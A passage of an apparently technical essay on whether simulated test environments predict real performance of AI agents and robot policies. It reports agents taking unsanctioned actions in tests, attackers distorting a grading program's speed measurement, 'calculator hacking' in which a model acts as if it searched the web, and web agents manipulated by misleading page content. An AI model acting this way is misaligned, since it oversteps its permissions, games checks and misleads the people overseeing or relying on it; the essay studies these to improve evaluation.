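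A simple percentage also gives every combination equal weight. The nine missing combinations could account for 1% of real requests or for half of them, so the tester should weight each combination by how often it occurs. Rare combinations that could cause serious harm need separate attention.

Coverage of situations is a better guide to a simulator's completeness for a car than for an agent. A car responds to almost everything by steering, braking or accelerating, and a driving simulator can model all three. An agent with a mail tool can respond to a single blocked refund in many different ways. A test environment could therefore cover all 72 combinations and still model few of the actions an agent might take in them.

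### A new agent needs new runs

Every estimate from the runs applies only to the agent that produced them, with the tools and budget it had. In AISI's July tests, the rate of unsanctioned action was 21% for Mythos 5 and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A tester who had run only Sol could not have predicted Mythos 5's rate with either Good–Turing or the rule of three.

A larger budget can have the same effect as a stronger model. If an agent has a 0.1% chance at each step of taking its first unmodelled action, 2% of 20-step runs will contain one, compared with 18% of 200-step runs. Improving an agent's tools and instructions may also change what it can do. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, which describes AISI's practice, notes that a pass rate alone does not show how much more a model could do with further work of this kind.

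In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), attack and repair alternate until the overall budget runs out or the attacker uses up its own budget without success. If the attacker finds no flaw, a different attacker or more effort might still find one. On one KernelBench task, Zhong and colleagues' attackers twice found a way to distort the measured speed when they could read the grading program, but never in 49 attempts without that access. By the rule of three, those failures put the chance of success per attempt below about 6% for an attacker without access, but they don't bound the chance for an attacker with it.

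Developers can prepare an environment for stronger agents by giving a weaker attacker extra information and repairing the flaws it finds. On KernelBench, these repairs withstood attacks by two stronger agents. On Terminal-Bench, the stronger model still succeeded in 17% of attacks, so environments prepared this way still need to be retested.

A tester evaluating a new agent can reuse the list of real actions, the check of the intended route, the do-nothing agent's results and the comparison with recorded calls, as long as neither the environment nor the real setting has changed. The tester does have to measure p again, sort the new runs, recalculate the estimates and repeat the search for flaws with an attacker at least as capable as the new agent. If that agent takes actions that aren't on the original list, the tester also has to update the list.

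## Comparing results in simulation with results in reality

The most direct way to check an incomplete environment is to run the same agents in it and in the real setting, then compare the results. The comparison shows how much all the gaps together change the outcome, including gaps that nobody has noticed. Listing actions, replaying calls and reading logs can each expose particular gaps, but they don't show this combined effect.

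### Scores, rankings and failures

Results in simulation and reality can agree in three ways. Agents may get similar scores in both, rank in the same order, or fail for the same reasons. The invented results below, for three agents at the refund desk, show that one kind of agreement doesn't guarantee the others.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Main cause of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real desk | 62% | 60% | 58% | misread policy |
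| Simulator 1 | 42% | 40% | 38% | misread policy |
| Simulator 2 | 59% | 60% | 61% | misread policy |
| Simulator 3 | 62% | 60% | 58% | empty tool replies |

Simulator 1 ranks the agents correctly, but its scores are 20 points too low. Simulator 2's scores are all within three points of the real ones, but it reverses the ranking. Simulator 3 gets both the scores and the ranking right, but by coincidence. If a developer rewrote the policy more clearly, the agents would improve at the real desk but hardly at all in simulator 3.

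Researchers usually report the Pearson correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line. Simulator 1 has a correlation of 1 despite its 20-point error, and simulator 2 has −1. *Mean bias error*, which *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) uses for surgical robots, is the average simulated score minus the average real one. It is −20 points for simulator 1 and zero for simulator 2, whose errors cancel out.

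A third measure, the mean maximum rank violation, shows how large the ranking mistakes are. For each agent, it takes the largest real difference from any agent that the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it, then averages these differences across agents. In simulator 2 the differences are 4, 2 and 4 points, an average of 3.3. The simulator gets the order completely wrong, but a company that relied on that order would lose at most four points.

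A company choosing between agents needs the simulation to rank them in the same order as they would rank in reality. If it is deciding whether an agent is good enough to use, it needs the simulated score to match the real one. A developer looking for something to fix needs the agent to fail in simulation in the same ways it fails in reality. Jakobi's test for a robot controller was whether it reliably did its task on the real robot, which required neither matching scores nor a matching order.

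### Robots that slid along walls

*Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) compared results in Habitat, the indoor simulator in which robots slid along walls, with results in reality. The robot was given the distance and direction to a point and had to drive there. It succeeded if it stopped within 20 cm of the point in at most 200 steps.

The researchers arranged cardboard boxes in a 6.5 by 10 metre room in three ways, scanned each arrangement with a 3D camera and loaded the scans into the Habitat simulator. They gave the simulated robot the size and camera view of the real one, and used the same code to control both. They ran each of nine navigation models, which differed in their sensors and training, 45 times in the real room and 45 times in the simulated one, with the same starting points and goals. The real runs took 40.5 hours, and the simulated runs took less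 than a minute.

With settings close to those of a public 2019 Habitat competition, the correlation between success rates in simulation and on a real robot was only 0.18. All but one of the models succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their success on the robot varied widely. On a second measure, which also rewards short routes, the correlation was 0.603, and 9 of the 36 pairs of models ranked in a different order in simulation than in reality.

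One cause was the way Habitat handled collisions. A simulated robot that hit an obstacle slid along it, a common behavior in simulators that makes steering smoother for human users. The models had learned to drive into walls and slide around corners, but the real robot's bump sensors made it stop when it hit something. Habitat also measured each step as a straight line, so a recorded route could pass through a wall and be shorter than any possible route.

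Kadian and colleagues then tried the simulator with and without sliding, and with eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best combination was no sliding and no random error, which raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.844 for success and from 0.603 to 0.875 for the route measure, and cut the number of wrongly ordered pairs to five. The result for random error is surprising, since no real robot moves exactly. They suspect that their model of the error didn't match the conditions in the room.

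The scores still differed. On the route measure, which has a maximum of 1, the models averaged 0.57 on the real robot, 0.67 in the original simulator and 0.52 in the corrected one. The best model ranked first in both versions of the simulator, but its lead in the original was only 0.01, so that correct result was mostly luck.

The correlation of 0.844 would probably be lower for a new set of models, because the researchers picked the best of 22 settings using the same nine models on which they report the result, and made no new real runs to check it. This is the optimiser's curse again, applied to the simulator instead of the agent. With only nine models, the result is also consistent with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.97, by a standard approximation. The case for switching off sliding is stronger than the statistics alone suggest, because real robots can't slide.

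### Learning where a simulator is accurate

Koos, Mouret and Doncieux instead left the simulator unchanged and learned which of its results to trust. *Crossing the Reality Gap* demonstrates this on a four-legged robot whose gait depends on just two numbers. The best evolved gaits covered an average of 1,294 mm in ten seconds in simulation, but only 411 mm on the real robot.

Because only two numbers varied, the researchers could map the whole range of gaits, using 5,500 trials in simulation and 5,500 on the robot. The simulated map had four peaks, while the real one had a single main peak. Many gaits still covered more than 900 mm both in simulation and on the robot. The simulator was accurate for these gaits and wrong mainly about those that depended on slipping feet or an unstable body.

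A *transferability function* takes a description of a gait and predicts how closely its simulation matches reality. The method learns this function while it searches for a good gait:

1. A population of 40 gaits evolves in simulation.
2. Every 20 generations, the researchers run the gait that differs most from the others on the real robot, and measure how far its path departs from the simulated one.
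3. The program predicts the match for untested gaits from the tested ones, giving more weight to those that behave similarly in simulation. It compares distance covered, average body height and final heading.
4. Evolution favours gaits that both travel far in simulation and have a good predicted match.

After 200 generations and about ten real tests, the gaits performed similarly in simulation and reality. They also went further on the real robot than gaits from the other methods, including one that evolved gaits directly on the robot with 20 tests. They fell short of the best gait in either setting, which covered about 1.5 m. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (2013) reports that a later gait found this way walked 1.19 m in simulation and 1.09 m in reality.

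A tester could use the same prediction to decide which runs to trust, though not to steer the agent away from behavior the simulator gets wrong, as a designer can when evolving gaits. Suppose a few paired runs show that the simulated refund desk matches the real one when a refund goes through normally, but not when the agent writes to the payments department. The tester could keep the simulated result for the first kind of run and use real clerks for the second. This method fails for an agent whose runs resemble none of the paired ones.

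### Recent tests of robot policies

Many robots now run on vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models can attempt so many tasks that testing every task on hardware is impractical. Several groups have therefore built simulators and checked the simulated results against results from real robots.

*PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turns short videos of a real room into a simulated copy. The researchers compared four policies in six rooms, with 20 real runs per policy in each. The correlation between simulated and real results averaged 0.9, and the lowest for any room was 0.81. On LIBERO, an older hand-built benchmark, nearly all the policies scored between 90% and 95%, although their real performance ranged from poor to very good. LIBERO couldn't rank the policies because almost all of them passed,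 and Habitat's original settings had the same problem.

Policy rankings from the simulated copies were not reliable until Jain and colleagues had briefly trained each policy on about 350 simulated demonstrations from other rooms. The simulated scores are therefore for adapted versions of the policies. Too much of this training weakened the correlation between simulated and real results.

Other groups use a video model, which generates what the robot's cameras would show after each movement. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) compares eight policies on five tasks and reports more than 1,600 real trials. The simulator ranked the policies accurately but underestimated their success rates. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) also found strong correlations, but its simulated scores were slightly too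 high, so no single correction would suit every simulator of this type. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 across eight policies, and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports an average error of 2.41 percentage points over 90 matched sessions.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) is the most useful study for separating the kinds of agreement. It tested five policies on nine tabletop tasks, in three simulators and on real robots, while varying the lighting, layout, instruction wording or object to be handled.

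| | Average score correlation | Average ranking correlation | Change that hurt the policies most |
|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | 0.785 | 0.700 | unfamiliar object |
| VLA-Arena | 0.725 | 0.575 | layout |
| SIMPLER | 0.402 | 0.400 | layout |
| Real robots | – | – | unfamiliar object |

VLA-Arena's scores track real-world scores almost as closely as REALM's do, but a developer who relied on VLA-Arena would work on the wrong weakness. SIMPLER doesn't test unfamiliar objects. The averages also hide large differences between types of change. VLA-Arena's ranking of the policies matched the real one perfectly when the wording changed, but had zero correlation with it when the lighting and appearance changed.

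These rankings are uncertain because each policy had at most 45 real runs under each type of change. Chance alone could move a success rate near 50% by about 15 points in either direction.

A simulator may reveal a real weakness but understate its severity. In *VagueBench* (2026), giving robots less context lowered their success rate by about 15 points in simulation, but by 40 points in real experiments, from 50% to 10%.

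### Combining a few real runs with many simulated ones

A tester with a biased simulator can measure the bias on a small number of paired runs and subtract it. Suppose an agent passes 80% of several thousand simulated runs at the refund desk. The tester repeats 100 of the same cases at the real desk, where the agent passes 70, compared with 78 in simulation. The simulator overstates the pass rate by eight points on these cases, so the corrected estimate is 72%.

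The corrected estimate is more precise than the 100 real runs alone only if simulation and reality disagree on few enough pairs, fewer than about 22 in this example. The real runs alone give a margin of error of about nine points. If 12 of the 100 pairs disagree (ten passes only in simulation, two only in reality), the margin of the corrected estimate falls to about 6.6 points. If 40 disagree (24 and 16), it rises to about 12.3 points, even though the average bias is still eight points.

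SureSim, a method in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), uses paired simulated and real runs to put confidence intervals on a robot's real performance. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI in robotics, extra simulated runs did not make SureSim's estimates more precise when the paired results were weakly correlated. A simulator can therefore rank policies well on average but predict individual runs poorly.

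### Software agents in copied and live settings

Such comparisons are much rarer for language-model agents. Few published studies run the same agents on the same tasks on both a copied website and the live one. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) notes that recent tests on live sites found agents completing far fewer tasks than earlier results had suggested. But those tests also used different tasks, so they don't measure the accuracy of any particular copy.

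*When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) tested whether misleading content on a page could manipulate web agents, first on synthetic pages and then on test versions of pages from 26 real websites. Manipulation succeeded 12.4% less often on the versions of real pages. When the researchers excluded runs where an agent simply failed to do the task, manipulation succeeded more than 70% of the time, in line with the synthetic pages, so the agents hadn't become better at resisting it. A tester who saw only the raw score could have wrongly concluded that agents are safer on real sites.

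Copies of websites can also be useful for training without being accurate tests. *Fara-1.5* (2026) trained a web agent on copies of four sites and raised its success rate on the live versions from 73.4% to 83.4%. This improvement doesn't show that an agent's score on a copy matches its score on the live site.

Live websites are also a poor standard of comparison. *TimeWarp* (2026) points out that their content changes between runs and that bot defences interfere with automated tests. An agent may therefore fail because the site blocked it, not because it lacked skill. *ClawBench* (2026) describes a trade-off between the realism of live sites and the repeatability of closed copies. A fair comparison would test the agent on the live site and its copy at about the same time, several times each, and record which failures the site caused.

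Another reason for the shortage is that many companies have no test score to compare with results in use. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 75% of the teams in its case studies evaluated their agents without a benchmark, relying on user feedback, monitoring and trials of alternative versions. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) proposes judging agent benchmarks by how well their rankings predict rankings elsewhere, but acknowledges that this still needs testing. The studies of simulated and human customers, and Andon Labs' real shops, provide only partial comparisons.

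### Forecasts checked against deployment

In the largest comparison for language models, Williams and colleagues replayed recorded conversations using new models to forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT, then compared the forecasts with the rates after release. Across 60 forecasts for three models, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast direction was correct 84% of the time.

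That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because even a crude forecast will correlate well with the outcome if some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the researchers compared their method with the assumption that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation was closer to the actual rate for 11 of the 20 kinds, but no better overall. It was more useful where rates had changed substantially, with a smaller error in 8 of 11 cases.

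The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2. To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own recorded conversations. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came from differences between the simulated and real systems, not from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

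OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the company's existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from these incidents. It says that improving the model on those tests led to safer behaviour in use. This is evidence that the new tests measured something relevant, but OpenAI also added monitoring and other safeguards, and the account doesn't separate their effects from the effect of improving the model.

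### Few systems, and stronger ones to come

A high correlation across a few systems is weak evidence that simulated results match real ones. If simulated and real scores for four policies were unrelated and normally distributed, every correlation from −1 to 1 would be equally likely, so the correlation would be 0.9 or higher by chance 5% of the time. Jain and colleagues' result is stronger than this because it held in six rooms, though they tested the same policies in each. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) checked its simulator against reality on a single task with three policies. Two succeeded in both settings and one failed in both, which shows only that the simulator can distinguish policies that differ greatly.

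The choice of agents also affects the correlation. Comparing one very bad agent with several good ones almost guarantees a high correlation, but a buyer usually wants to choose among the good ones. A tester should therefore calculate the correlation separately for agents of similar ability.

A simulation that accurately predicted real results for past systems may not do so for a more capable one. SIMPLER's developers reported a strong correlation between simulated and real results for the robot policies of 2024, but Jain and colleagues say that it no longer holds for recent ones. Many newer policies use a camera on the robot's wrist, which SIMPLER cannot simulate. The older policies didn't need that view, so its absence did not affect their scores.

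The same could happen at the refund desk. Suppose five agents use only the six working tools, and each scores nearly the same in simulation as in reality. If a sixth agent often writes to the payments department, the earlier agreement provides no evidence about the runs in which it does so. A tester can use p to decide when to repeat the comparison, since the earlier agreement may not hold for a new agent with a much higher p than the first five.

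### Behaviour that nobody can safely test for real

Real tests are often hardest to run where a wrong result would matter most. The Veo study describes hardware tests of safety as often infeasible, because a scene with a knife or broken glass can endanger people and the robot. The study instead searched for unsafe behaviour in simulation and then reproduced some examples on real robots. This can confirm that a simulated danger is real, but it can't reveal dangers the simulator missed.

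Rates of rare behaviour are hard to compare between simulation and reality because measuring the real rate takes many conversations. If an agent discloses a passenger's travel plans in one of every 10,000 real conversations, a tester would need about 30,000 to expect three cases, and even three would give only a rough estimate of the rate.

A tester can instead compare the harmless parts of a dangerous task. At the refund desk, the tester could send the same ordinary requests to the real and simulated payments departments and check whether they approve the same ones. Close agreement would be evidence that the simulated replies to ordinary requests are realistic, but it would not show how real clerks respond to skilled fraud. Testing that would require a controlled exercise with the airline's consent.
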